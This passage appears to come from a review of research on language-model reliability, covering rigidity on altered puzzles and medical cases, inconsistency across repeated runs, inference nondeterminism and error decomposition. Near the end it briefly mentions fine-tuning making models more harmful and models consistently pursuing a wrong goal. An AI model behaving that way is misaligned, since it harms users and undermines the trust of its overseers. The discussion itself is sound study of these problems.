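Huang and colleagues also came close to giving models practice by showing them the original problem and its solution just before the altered one. This helped nearly every model when the original method still worked. When the method failed, large commercial models corrected 24% to 40% of their earlier errors, presumably because the old solution contained useful mathematics, but they also failed many problems they had solved without the example. For most models, the net gain was less than 5 percentage points. The altered problem was the same with and without the example, so its difficulty can't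 explain the new errors.

### When longer reasoning does harm

Jang and colleagues compared models with and without long reasoning on 84 altered maths problems and 80 altered puzzles based on ten classics. The altered puzzles are much easier than the originals, so a model that can solve a classic should easily solve its altered versions. The table shows the share of puzzles that each of four models solved, averaged over 16 attempts per puzzle.

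| Model | Without long reasoning | With long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5% | 38.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% | 65.6% |

All four models can answer with or without reasoning, so the first three often had the knowledge they needed, and reasoning led them away from it. Gemini did no worse with reasoning, which suggests that the problem isn't inherent in long reasoning. Jang and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning causes it, but they didn't compare training methods, and reasoning models differ from ordinary ones in other ways.

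The same thing happened when the researchers gave Qwen3-32B altered maths problems from AIME and cut its reasoning short, making it answer after a set number of tokens.

| Limit on reasoning | Altered AIME problems | Original AIME problems |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 51.5% | 28.7% |
| 6,000 tokens | 39.7% | 50.0% |
| 10,000 tokens | 36.0% | 57.4% |
| No limit | 29.6% | 72.8% |

The altered set has only 34 problems and each figure is uncertain by about 7 points, but the two columns clearly run in opposite directions. If the altered problems were too hard for the model, less reasoning shouldn't have helped. A developer can't fix this with a low reasoning limit, because accuracy on ordinary problems would collapse.

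Models seem to slip into the old solution gradually. Jang and colleagues compared each paragraph of a model's reasoning with the solutions to the original and altered problems. Accuracy stayed fairly steady until about 40% of the paragraphs were closer to the original solution, then fell sharply. When reasoning models got a problem wrong, this share tended to rise as the reasoning went on.

Misreading the question can't be the main cause of these failures, because Qwen3-32B noticed the changes to the puzzles more often with long reasoning and still did worse. The researchers had another language model judge whether the first 15 paragraphs of reasoning reflected the altered conditions. On the puzzles, the reasoning reflected them in 84% of attempts without long reasoning and 96% with it. Among those attempts, Qwen3-32B solved 74% without long reasoning and only 38% with it. The judge may have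 made mistakes, but they would have to be large and one-sided to produce a gap this size.

A model can also detect a strange condition but treat it as the user's typing error. One puzzle included an explicit statement that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem (a classic about moving discs between pegs), and one model treated the statement as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi anyway. This assumption can be reasonable. If nine in ten people who send a garbled version of a famous puzzle have copied it wrongly, answering the famous version helps most of them. A better reply would answer the question as written and mention the resemblance.

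Jang and colleagues tested this explanation by telling Qwen3-32B that the problem had no typos and that it must follow the instructions. Accuracy on the altered AIME problems rose from 29.6% to between 36% and 43%, depending on the wording, compared with 72.8% on the original problems. The best wording closed about 13 points of the 43-point gap, and some of that gain may have come from the reminder to follow instructions, so the typo explanation probably accounts for less than a third of the gap.

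### Misleading medical cases

The best evidence of how often people would make the same mistakes, which neither of these maths tests measures, comes from mARC-QA. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) describes this set of 100 multiple-choice medical questions. In one question, a patient takes a drug that prevents blood clots, a detail that often precedes a brain bleed in medical texts. This patient has no brain, so a brain bleed is impossible, but GPT-4o still raised the possibility. Other questions give a test result near the usual threshold for treatment and a reason why that threshold doesn't apply. In 53 questions, one option is to seek more information.

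Five physicians averaged 66%. The best models were DeepSeek-R1 at 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 50%, and o1 at 48%. The physicians had two hours, or 72 seconds a question, and might have scored higher with more time. On 20 of the 100 questions, most of the physicians answered wrong. DeepSeek-R1 scored 51% on those 20, and the physicians scored 36%. On the other 80, DeepSeek-R1 must have scored about 52%, against 73% for the physicians. Its accuracy hardly depended on which questions the physicians found difficult, so it probably wasn't misled by the same things.

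Kim and colleagues tried to rule out missing knowledge by including only questions that at least two of three physicians thought reasonable for a medical graduate. Some errors still look more like false beliefs than habits. When a patient's blood pressure couldn't be taken in the usual way because of an amputation, o1 falsely claimed that special cuffs can measure it on the forehead. The questions also have no ordinary versions for comparison, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't formally shown that the test measures the Einstellung effect.

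*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares diagnoses within 5,383 pairs of patient cases. The second case in each pair keeps most of the patient's story but changes the key symptoms, so the correct diagnosis is different. GPT-5 diagnosed 54% of the first cases correctly, but got both cases right in only 16% of pairs. When it diagnosed the first case correctly, it gave the same diagnosis for the altered case 52% of the time.

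GPT-5's 52% rate of repeating the old diagnosis is weaker evidence of rigidity than it appears, because the researchers started from cases in which two diagnoses were almost equally likely. Someone choosing between the two at random would get half the first cases right, then repeat the old diagnosis in half of the altered ones. GPT-5's low rate of switching to the correct new diagnosis is stronger evidence: 29% after a correct first answer, compared with 50% for random choice. Even this may overstate the rigidity, because counting only pairs with a correct first answer selects those in which the model was already more likely to give the old diagnosis.

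Chen and colleagues also conclude that more capable models are more prone to the effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was less accurate than GPT-5 on the first cases and repeated the old diagnosis less often, at 43%. But it was no better at using the new evidence. Both models switched to the correct diagnosis in 29% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 more often gave a third diagnosis that was also wrong.

They also sorted GPT-5's errors by cause. In more than 35% of the errors, the model never mentioned the decisive symptoms. In the rest, it mentioned them but analysed them too little or explained them away. Prompting might reduce both kinds of error. When a system based on Qwen3-32B listed the patient's symptoms separately from its first guesses and checked each candidate diagnosis against medical sources, the share of pairs in which it diagnosed both cases correctly rose from 12% to 20%.

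### Controls that separate the explanations

The same wrong answer can have several causes, and a lower score on altered problems doesn't show which one is at work.

| Explanation | Control | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model remembers the original answer | Change the numbers but keep the method | Accuracy falls although the method still works |
| The altered problem is harder | Use a change that makes the problem easier | The errors mostly disappear |
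| The model lacks the knowledge | Ask for the necessary fact or method separately | It fails there too |
| The model misread the question | Check whether its working reflects the change | Most errors occur where it doesn't |
| The model assumes a typing error | State that the change is deliberate | The errors mostly disappear |
| Rigidity | Compare wrong answers with the original solution, after applying the other controls | The old solution keeps appearing |

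No single test includes all of these controls. Jang and colleagues' puzzles come close, because they are easier than the originals, the models usually recognized the change, and the same models did better in another mode. The Sokoban experiment in the previous section gives clearer evidence, because the researchers could show that the model's moves would have solved the puzzle under the old commands. Together, these results are good evidence that some models are rigid. They don't show that rigidity causes the whole drop in scores on an altered benchmark, and the hand-checked errors in *MATH-Perturb* suggest that it caused a minority of the failures there.

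The controls also become less useful over time. Once researchers publish an altered problem, it can enter the training data of later models, which may then remember the new answer as well as the old one. A high score would therefore be convincing only on newly altered problems.

### Unfamiliar games

All these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and models have since improved enormously on another kind of test. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to try actions, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. People can solve all the games. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people take, so a model can't do well by trying everything. This matters because software can try a great many moves. In an early version of the competition, the time limit allowed up to 96,000 steps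 per game (*Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, 2025).

In March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.50%. The foundation reported 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). A harness is the software that presents the game to the model and carries out its moves. The March and September figures are for the foundation's Standard harness. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness, which uses OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in view.

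The difference between 62.7% and 99.9% can't come from the model's weights, so it must come from the software around them. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) treats games as a different environment if even their written description changes or their images are left out, and it compares agents only when both are the same. By that rule, only the Standard figures show progress between models. A low score also may not mean the model is rigid, since a model that loses track of what it has tried may repeat a useless move.

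The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% is strong evidence that language models can adapt to unfamiliar environments, but much weaker evidence about the Einstellung effect. An altered puzzle is difficult because a well-known solution competes with the right one, while a new game has no well-known solution. A model could become very good at learning rules from scratch and still answer 144 when asked about infertile rabbits. Developers may also have trained newer models on similar games, which would make the games more familiar than they were in March.

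A correct result can also come from a rule the designers didn't intend, so *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) evaluated the rules that models gave as well as their answers. It tested them on ConceptARC, a related set of puzzles without interaction, and found that they came close to human accuracy and sometimes beat it. A model that relies on an accidental pattern may play well until the pattern no longer holds.

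With a small change, games like these would be a good test of rigidity. One copy of a model could play several levels and learn a method that works, while a second copy plays none of them. Both would then play a level that looks the same but has one different rule. If the experienced copy needed more actions, its earlier success would be the cause, because the two copies have identical weights. This would be Luchins's experiment with a proper comparison group, which tests based on famous puzzles can't provide.

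## How often do models give different results on the same task?

Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the altered seating problem from the previous section on some attempts but not others. That problem was hard, but models also give different answers to questions most people find easy, and agents often fail at tasks they completed on an earlier run.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary questions about text and images. Most of the researchers work at Google DeepMind. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

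The questions come in 136 families, each with a seed question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that each model answered every question six times, without web search or code. The strictest score is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers out of 16. The usual estimate of pass^4, the chance that four attempts at one question are all correct, falls from 1 to 1/3 if one of the six answers is wrong.

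OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the best results. It answered 97.8% of questions correctly on a single attempt, but it got all 16 answers right in only 92.4% of families. The top five models all solved every family at least once and scored between 96% and 98% on a single attempt. They got all 16 answers right in an average of 85.8% of families, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest score of the five, at 80.5%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model in the test scored 18.6%.

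If each of Astra's answers had the same independent 97.8% chance of being right, it would get all 16 answers in a family right only 70% of the time. It did so much more often because its errors were concentrated in a few families. When it made any mistakes in a family, it got between four and five of the 16 answers wrong on average. The score doesn't show whether Astra kept failing one variant, which would be a weakness on that version of the question, or occasionally failed all four, which would be variation between runs.

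Kelly and colleagues also asked whether models fail easy questions because they lack an ability or because they use it inconsistently. Solving every family at least once seems to point to inconsistency, though a model can also get a counting question right by luck. If it guesses among five plausible numbers, it has a 59% chance of being right at least once in four attempts and a 97% chance in 16. Solving a family at least once is therefore better evidence of ability for Astra, which is usually right, than for the weaker models.

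The test probably overstates how often models fail on easy questions in general. The researchers kept a seed question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They also chose questions where a failure would look absurd. The human raters made mistakes too, averaging 90.8% on a single attempt.

In *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, Rojas (2026) points out that OpenAI's models came first and second on a test Google built to rank its own models against competitors'. This makes it less likely that Google favoured its own models. The choice of questions may even have favoured OpenAI. Google selected them using five earlier models, two of its own, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If newer models share weaknesses with older ones from the same company, the test may contain more questions that are hard for Google's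 and Anthropic's models.

### Images and longer reasoning

Errors of visual perception made up 73% of all wrong answers, with misjudged positions, directions and paths at 31% and miscounted objects at 23%. These are shares of the errors, not error rates, so they partly depend on how many questions had images.

Letting models reason for longer helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbolic tasks. This is probably because longer reasoning gives a model a chance to recheck a calculation, but doesn't help much if the model has misread the picture. A model that sees five mugs where there are four can reason correctly from five and still give the wrong answer. Paying for more reasoning may therefore be a poor way to get dependable answers about images. Rojas adds that scores depend on how much computing each model uses per answer, so a change in settings could alter the rankings.

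### Agents that repeat a task

Agents have more chances to vary than models that answer a single question, because they choose a series of actions. In a study that appeared at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which asks agents to browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps, and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The τ-bench set originally had 50 tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24.

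The researchers set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it, so most of the variation between an agent's five runs of a task came from other sources, such as small numerical differences.

Their outcome-consistency score, (2p − 1)², comes from the variance of a task's results, p(1 − p). This variance has a maximum of 0.25, when p is 0.5. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)².

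A task with a success rate of 80% (p = 0.8) scores 0.36, which sounds much worse but describes the same behaviour. With five runs, a task can score only 1 (unanimous results), 0.36 (a four-to-one split) or 0.04 (a three-to-two split). An earlier preprint of the study stated the calculation incorrectly, so scores quoted from it may not match the published ones.

Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models, and even the newest did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Agents that could do a task often failed it on some attempts.

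Rabanser and colleagues also compared the actions agents took. Suppose on Monday a support agent looks up an order, checks the refund policy and pays the refund. On Tuesday it checks the policy first, then looks up the order and pays. The mix of actions is the same on both days, so the agent gets a perfect score for using the same types of action. But the first two steps have swapped places, so it scores only 0.33 for keeping the same sequence.

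Most agents showed this pattern, which the researchers call "what but not when" and take as evidence that agents need more stable planning. Some gap between the two scores is inevitable, because runs with the same sequence must have the same mix, but runs with the same mix can have different sequences. A different sequence may also be harmless. For example, the agent can read the policy before or after looking up the order, but it should do both before it pays.

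The resources used, such as money and time, also varied between runs, especially on GAIA. To score this variation, the researchers divide the standard deviation of each resource by its mean, average these ratios, and take the exponential of the negative result. If money were the only resource measured, and runs averaged $1 with a standard deviation of 50 cents, the score would be 0.61. A company could find this variation a nuisance even if every run succeeded, because it couldn't predict its bill or how long customers would wait.

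All these scores describe agents running in particular software. Rabanser and colleagues used one setup for each benchmark and acknowledge that a different one might give different results. They also caution that testing at a temperature of zero may make agents look more reliable than they are in practice, where developers may choose a higher temperature to improve accuracy. The two benchmarks cover only a small part of what people use agents for.

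### Rewording a request

To measure robustness to wording, Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task's instructions. They also tested agents with tools that failed with a probability of 20% and, separately, with changed field names and changed formats for dates and data.

Most models handled tool failures and format changes well. Sensitivity to paraphrases varied much more between models, and the newest ones generally showed only modest improvements. The researchers find it counterintuitive that an agent can handle a broken tool but not a reworded request. One possible explanation is that a broken tool usually returns an error message, which signals that the agent needs to try something else, while a misunderstood request produces no such signal.

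The paraphrase score has two weaknesses. GPT-4o may sometimes have changed the meaning of the instructions, for example by leaving out a condition, and an agent that then did the wrong task would look oversensitive to wording. The cap at 1 also makes scores too low on average. Suppose rewording has no real effect, but by chance an agent gets 63% accuracy on one set of instructions and 57% on the other. If the lower figure is for the paraphrases, the score is 0.90, but if it is for the originals, the score is capped at 1, so the errors don't cancel out. This bias matters most on τ-bench, which has only 26 tasks, but it's unlikely to explain the large differences between models because the same cap applied to all of them.

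*Humanity's First Exam* tests rewording and repetition together. This is closer to real use, because customers rarely send the same message twice and a company needs its agent to handle each new wording correctly the first time. But a combined score makes it harder to find the cause of a failure, so developers need to test the two separately before deciding what to fix.

### Are smaller models more consistent?

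Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. They suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways to solve a task. That may be true, but the formula for consistency could produce the same result even if it isn't.

Because (2p − 1)² treats success and failure alike, an agent that fails on every run gets a perfect score. Suppose a small model completes each task in a set with probability 0.05, and a large one with probability 0.7. The small model's consistency score is 0.81 and the large one's is 0.16, although the large one is more useful. To test the researchers' explanation, we would need to compare models on tasks that both usually complete.

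The formula may also explain why, on GAIA, each model's consistency typically either rose or fell steadily as tasks got harder. This surprised the researchers, since one might expect consistency to be lowest on tasks of medium difficulty, with agents nearly always completing the easy ones and nearly always failing the hard ones. But consistency would rise for a weak model that went from sometimes succeeding to never succeeding, and fall for a strong one that went from always succeeding to sometimes succeeding.

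If a benchmark's answer key is wrong, an agent that gives the right answer five times is marked wrong five times but still gets a perfect consistency score. Removing the faulty tasks from τ-bench improved accuracy for all the agents but did not reliably improve consistency. Consistency scores should therefore be reported together with accuracy scores.

### Giving the same wrong answer

A study of ChatGPT shows that agreement between runs is a poor sign that an answer is right. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists are rethinking how much we can trust ChatGPT*, Mesut Cicek and colleagues collected 719 hypotheses from 127 business research papers. For each hypothesis, they asked ChatGPT ten times, using the same prompt, whether the research supported it.

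| | ChatGPT-3.5, 2024 | GPT-5 mini, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 76.5% | 80% |
| Hypotheses answered correctly all ten times | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| Unsupported hypotheses recognised | 13.6% | 16.4% |

Some hypotheses got five "true" answers and five "false" ones. But GPT-5 mini's biggest weakness was that it systematically accepted unsupported hypotheses, recognising only 16.4% of them as unsupported.

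GPT-5 mini's average accuracy doesn't reveal this because most of the hypotheses were supported. At most about 24% can have been unsupported, and only if GPT-5 mini was right about every supported one. A program that always answered "true" would therefore have scored at least 76%, within 4 points of GPT-5 mini, without ever changing its answer. The researchers adjusted accuracy for a 50% chance of guessing correctly, which is a much lower baseline than always answering "true".

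GPT-5 mini got 72.9% of the hypotheses right every time. On the rest, it was correct on only about 26% of attempts. Repeating the question and taking a majority vote would have given the wrong answer for most of these.

The researchers think the model tends to confirm whatever statement it receives. If it had to judge from the hypothesis alone, a simpler explanation is that "true" was the best guess, because authors usually publish hypotheses that their results support. This would resemble the fallback described earlier, where a classifier sends unfamiliar messages to the most common department. It would still be a serious fault in a tool meant to find research claims that fail. The researchers also note that published results aren't always true, so some of the "correct" answers may be wrong.

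Language models can also give the same essay different grades. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured how much of the variation in models' scores came from differences between essays and how much came from the models themselves. On a dependability scale where 1 is perfect, nine of the 12 models reached 0.80 with a single score per essay. The other three needed the average of two scores.

Agreement with human raters was harder to achieve. On each of four sets of essays, the study compared the models' errors with the typical difference between two trained raters. The best model's errors were smaller than that difference on one set and larger on the other three. Setting the temperature to zero made the scores more repeatable but hardly changed how harshly each model graded. A harsh model would give a student much the same low mark every time, so a second score would make the mark look more trustworthy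 without making it more accurate.

### What an average score leaves out

Average accuracy doesn't show how much an agent's answers vary between attempts, how it responds to rewording, or which kinds of request it gets wrong. Suppose three support agents each decide 80% of refund requests correctly. In the table, a fifth of requests are invalid, and a fifth of both valid and invalid requests use informal wording.

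| How the agent fails | Accuracy | Same result when repeated? | Same result when reworded? | Invalid requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes random mistakes on one request in five | 80% | Not always | Not always | 80% |
| Gets every informally worded request wrong | 80% | Yes | Not always | 80% |
| Approves every request | 80% | Yes | Yes | 0% |

The company could reduce the random mistakes by having the agent check its decisions, and could train the second agent on more informal messages. The agent that approves everything needs examples of requests it should refuse. Someone who saw only the three accuracy scores would have no reason to treat the agents differently, and if they also measured consistency, they might choose the one that never refuses.

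Failures are easier to manage if an agent's confidence ratings show when they are likely. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence after each task. Newer models' ratings matched their average success rates better, but on GAIA the models were not noticeably better at rating their successes above their failures. If an agent reports 80% confidence after every task and succeeds 80% of the time, its ratings match its success rate exactly, but a company couldn't use them to pick out the fifth of its decisions that need checking.

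### Will more capable models solve the problem?

One objection to this research is that unreliability is just a lack of ability and will disappear as models improve. This is partly true, since an agent that completes each task with probability 0.999 will complete 16 in a row 98% of the time, whatever kind of mistakes it makes. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that leading models made significant progress on the test in six months. Some of that progress may come from how the researchers chose the questions. They looked for ones that certain models had failed in May and June, which puts those models at a disadvantage against later ones with different weaknesses.

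Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model releases, while their overall reliability score improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. The score combines consistency, robustness and how well confidence predicts success. In Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, a web summary of the study, the same team concludes that scaling alone won't solve the reliability problem.

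Their evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion, because consistency can fall while a model is getting better. A model that always fails a task has a consistency score of 1. When it learns to succeed half the time, the score drops to 0, and it returns to 1 only when the model always succeeds. Across many tasks at different stages, these changes can cancel out. Flat consistency alongside rising accuracy might therefore mean that models are partway to a solution, or that ability doesn't help. The weak progress on paraphrases is better evidence against the objection, because a model can't score well on that measure by always failing.

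As models become more capable, they should eventually become reliable on any fixed set of easy tasks. But people tend to give more capable models harder work, so there will probably always be tasks that a model can do only some of the time. They also tend to give these models more work. At Astra's average accuracy of 97.8%, a company that handled 1,000 requests would expect about 22 mistakes. For an even chance of no mistakes, it would need a model with 99.93% accuracy.

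Inconsistent results matter more when nobody checks the work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its output, but unacceptable if it acts alone. Better models may therefore create a new reliability problem if their lower error rate leads companies to stop reviewing their output.

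## What causes the variation, and does it grow with longer tasks and larger models?

A deployed model's weights are the same on every run, so differences between answers to the same request must come from something else, usually the random sampling of tokens. Rounding on the server also contributes, and agents use websites and tools that may respond differently from one day to the next. Variation between training runs arises earlier and affects which model a company deploys.

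### Sampling and rounding

Sampling makes long texts diverge even when a model is nearly certain of every token. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.99 at each step and a single alternative 0.01, two runs would produce the same first 100 tokens only 14% of the time. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would raise this to 98%. Once two runs differ, each continues from its own text, so one early token can lead to a different method or conclusion, though often it changes only the wording.

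In practice, repeated runs differ even at a temperature of zero, when the software always picks the most likely token. This happens because computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

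Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) attributes the variation to changes in batch size, the number of requests a server processes together. The server's software splits long sums differently depending on the batch size, so one user's answer can depend on how busy the service is. The paper rejects the common explanation that the many cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finish their work in an unpredictable order, because multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result every time.

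Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. The model produced 80 different responses, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, but a similar difference in a calculation could change the answer.

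The researchers then rewrote the relevant operations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 texts came out the same. The fix made generation slower. On a smaller model, 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also names batch size as the largest cause, and describes adding the fix to SGLang, another program for running language models.

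Rounding can also disrupt reinforcement learning. The software that generates a model's answers often does its arithmetic differently from the software that updates the weights, so the answers come from a slightly different policy than the one being trained. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, the reward collapsed partway through training when nothing corrected for this difference. Training went smoothly with a standard correction or when both programs gave identical results.

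### Can training make a model less sensitive to rounding?

Rounding changes a token only when the two leading candidates are nearly tied. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared a small Qwen model's choices when it processed a text alone and in a batch of 32. In one test, 62 of 32,640 choices flipped, and in each of those the leading token had been at most about 5% more likely than the runner-up.

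More precise arithmetic reduces the number of flips. In another test of the same length, bfloat16, a common number format, produced 320 flips. Float16, which rounds less coarsely, produced 45, and float32 produced none but needs about twice as much memory and computing. The effect of batching can also depend on the length of the text. Batching had no effect with texts of 512 tokens, but with 384 tokens and batches of 8 or 16, it slightly changed the gap between the leading candidates at over half of the steps. Someone who tested only the longer texts would wrongly conclude that the model was perfectly repeatable.

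Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also tried to make near-ties rarer through training. Ordinary SFT reduced flips by 22%, because it made the model more confident on text like its training data. They then added a penalty whenever the top two tokens had similar scores. On school maths problems, the penalty cut flips from 197 with SFT alone to 128, and the share of answers that changed in a batch from 53.8% to 38.1%. Accuracy fell too, from 35.9% to 33.1%.

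The benefit was mostly limited to text similar to the training data. After training on Wikipedia articles, the share of steps at risk fell by 13% on similar articles, 5% on maths problems and 3% on code. Training a model on maths did not make it more repeatable at programming. Training also didn't change the rounding, so the remaining near-ties could still flip. All the models in these experiments had around half a billion parameters or fewer, and the effect may differ in larger ones.

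Fine-tuning can also make answers less stable. In *Gaokerena*, Ghassabi, Baradaran Kashani and colleagues (2026) adapted the multilingual model Aya-Expanse-8B to Persian medicine using articles and doctors' answers to patients. They gave both versions the same 168 exam questions five times. The original model chose the same option in all five runs for 44 questions, but the adapted model did for only 10, even though it was more accurate (38.7% against 34.5%).

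The accuracy gain is only seven questions and could be luck, but the loss of consistency is too large to dismiss as luck. Ghassabi and colleagues suspect that Aya-Expanse was vulnerable because it had learned from several teacher models with different biases. Alternatively, the new training may have weakened old answers, including wrong ones, without firmly establishing new ones. A third model, Med-Gemma, gave the same answer to each question on every run but scored 37.5%, slightly lower than the adapted model.

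Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured how often tiny changes in arithmetic altered a token, while Ghassabi and colleagues measured how often a model reached the same answer after writing out its reasoning. A model could improve on one measure and get worse on the other.

### Training the same model twice

Two runs of the same training recipe can end up far apart because of a tiny difference early on. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) partly trained a network, copied it, made a small change to one copy, and then trained both on the same examples in the same order. Early in training, changing a single weight was enough to send the copies to different solutions, meaning that networks with weights between theirs performed worse than either copy. Later changes had much less effect, and pretrained networks were far more stable than new ones. In some cases, though,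 more pretraining made a language model less stable during fine-tuning.

Models with different weights may still behave similarly, so we also need to compare the finished models' scores. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) repeated RL on programming problems three times for each of several settings. The standard deviation between runs was about half a percentage point or less for models with 32 billion parameters, and 0.7 to 1 point for models with 7 billion. With a standard deviation of 1 point, two runs of the same method would differ by at least a point about half the time, so a one-point lead could easily come from chance.

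Larger models don't always vary less. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that, in a model with 35 billion parameters, accuracy varied more between three runs than with any change to the data or method. Across these runs, the model always reasoned in Greek, as intended, and the length of its reasoning hardly changed, but the share of responses without the requested answer line ranged from 3% to 41%.

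The SFT before RL may also affect this variation. *PRIOR* (2026) compared two sets of SFT data for a model that works with images, and ran the same RL three times after each. The standard deviation in accuracy across runs was 1.08 points with one set and 0.19 with the other. Three runs each are too few to be sure the difference is real, because chance alone would produce a gap this large about 6% of the time if the underlying variation were the same.

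In safety tests, variation between runs can change the size of an effect without changing its direction. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) trained five copies of each model on each dataset, changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices in training. Fine-tuning made the models more harmful in every case, but in the most extreme example, a small Llama model's harmfulness score could be 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed.

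### How errors build up over a long task

A small error rate matters more when a task has many steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and the steps are independent, it has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of completing 100 steps without a mistake and about a 50% chance of completing 69. With 99.9% accuracy per step, it has a 90% chance of completing 100 steps.

Longer tasks don't always lower the consistency score (2p − 1)², where p is the probability of success, because an agent that always fails gets the same perfect score as one that always succeeds. Suppose an agent has an independent 99% chance of completing each step and must complete every step to succeed. It would score 0.96 on a single step, 0.07 on a task of 100 steps and 0.97 on a task of 500 steps, which it would almost always fail.

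The calculation also assumes that mistakes are permanent and unrelated. If the agent notices and repairs half of its mistakes, it completes 61% of the 100-step tasks instead of 37%. Mistakes may also cluster in particular tasks. If the agent misunderstands one task in 100 and gets every step of it wrong, but makes no mistakes in the other 99, it still gets 99% of all steps right and completes 99% of the tasks.

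Early mistakes can also cause later ones. A support agent that looks up the wrong order may check the wrong refund policy and then pay the wrong customer. These later mistakes make recovery harder and the damage greater, though they don't change the chance of a perfect run. An agent can still complete some tasks after a mistake, such as a search that finds nothing useful. The 37% figure therefore illustrates the danger of small error rates, but it doesn't reliably predict how a particular agent will perform. A company would learn more by testing the agent on complete tasks.

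### Separating scatter from consistent mistakes

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) argue that randomness usually builds up over a series of actions unless something corrects it. They wanted to know whether models mostly fail by repeating the same mistake or by doing something different each time. The answer could affect which dangers developers should prepare for, since consistently pursuing the wrong goal and behaving erratically are different problems.

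They divide a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is the scatter of its answers around that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. For a set of questions, Hägele and colleagues divide the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors. Statisticians usually measure bias and variance across many models trained on different data or with different seeds. Hägele and colleagues instead use one model and vary its sampled tokens and, in multiple-choice tests, the example questions in its prompt.

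The Brier score, one of the researchers' three measures of error, illustrates the split. One set of values gives the correct option a 1 and the others a 0, and a second set does the same for the option the model chooses. The score is the sum of the squared differences between the two sets. In the table, four models answer a question with four options, of which A is correct.

| Answers over many attempts | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
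|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| A 60% of the time, B 40% | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| A 90% of the time, B 10% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Each option 25% of the time | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 0.50 |

Error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, can rise even as a model becomes more reliable. If a model improves from 60% to 90% correct, its total error falls by three-quarters and its variance also falls. But bias² falls faster, so error-incoherence rises from 0.60 to 0.90. Guessing at random scores only 0.50, because the average guess is also far from the correct answer.

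The paper's main results for multiple-choice questions use KL divergence instead. Error is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct option. The model's average answer is the geometric mean of each option's probability across attempts, rescaled so the probabilities add up to one. Bias² is the divergence of the correct answer from this average, and variance is the mean divergence of the average from the individual answers. All three measures gave similar patterns.

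### Reasoning length, difficulty and model size

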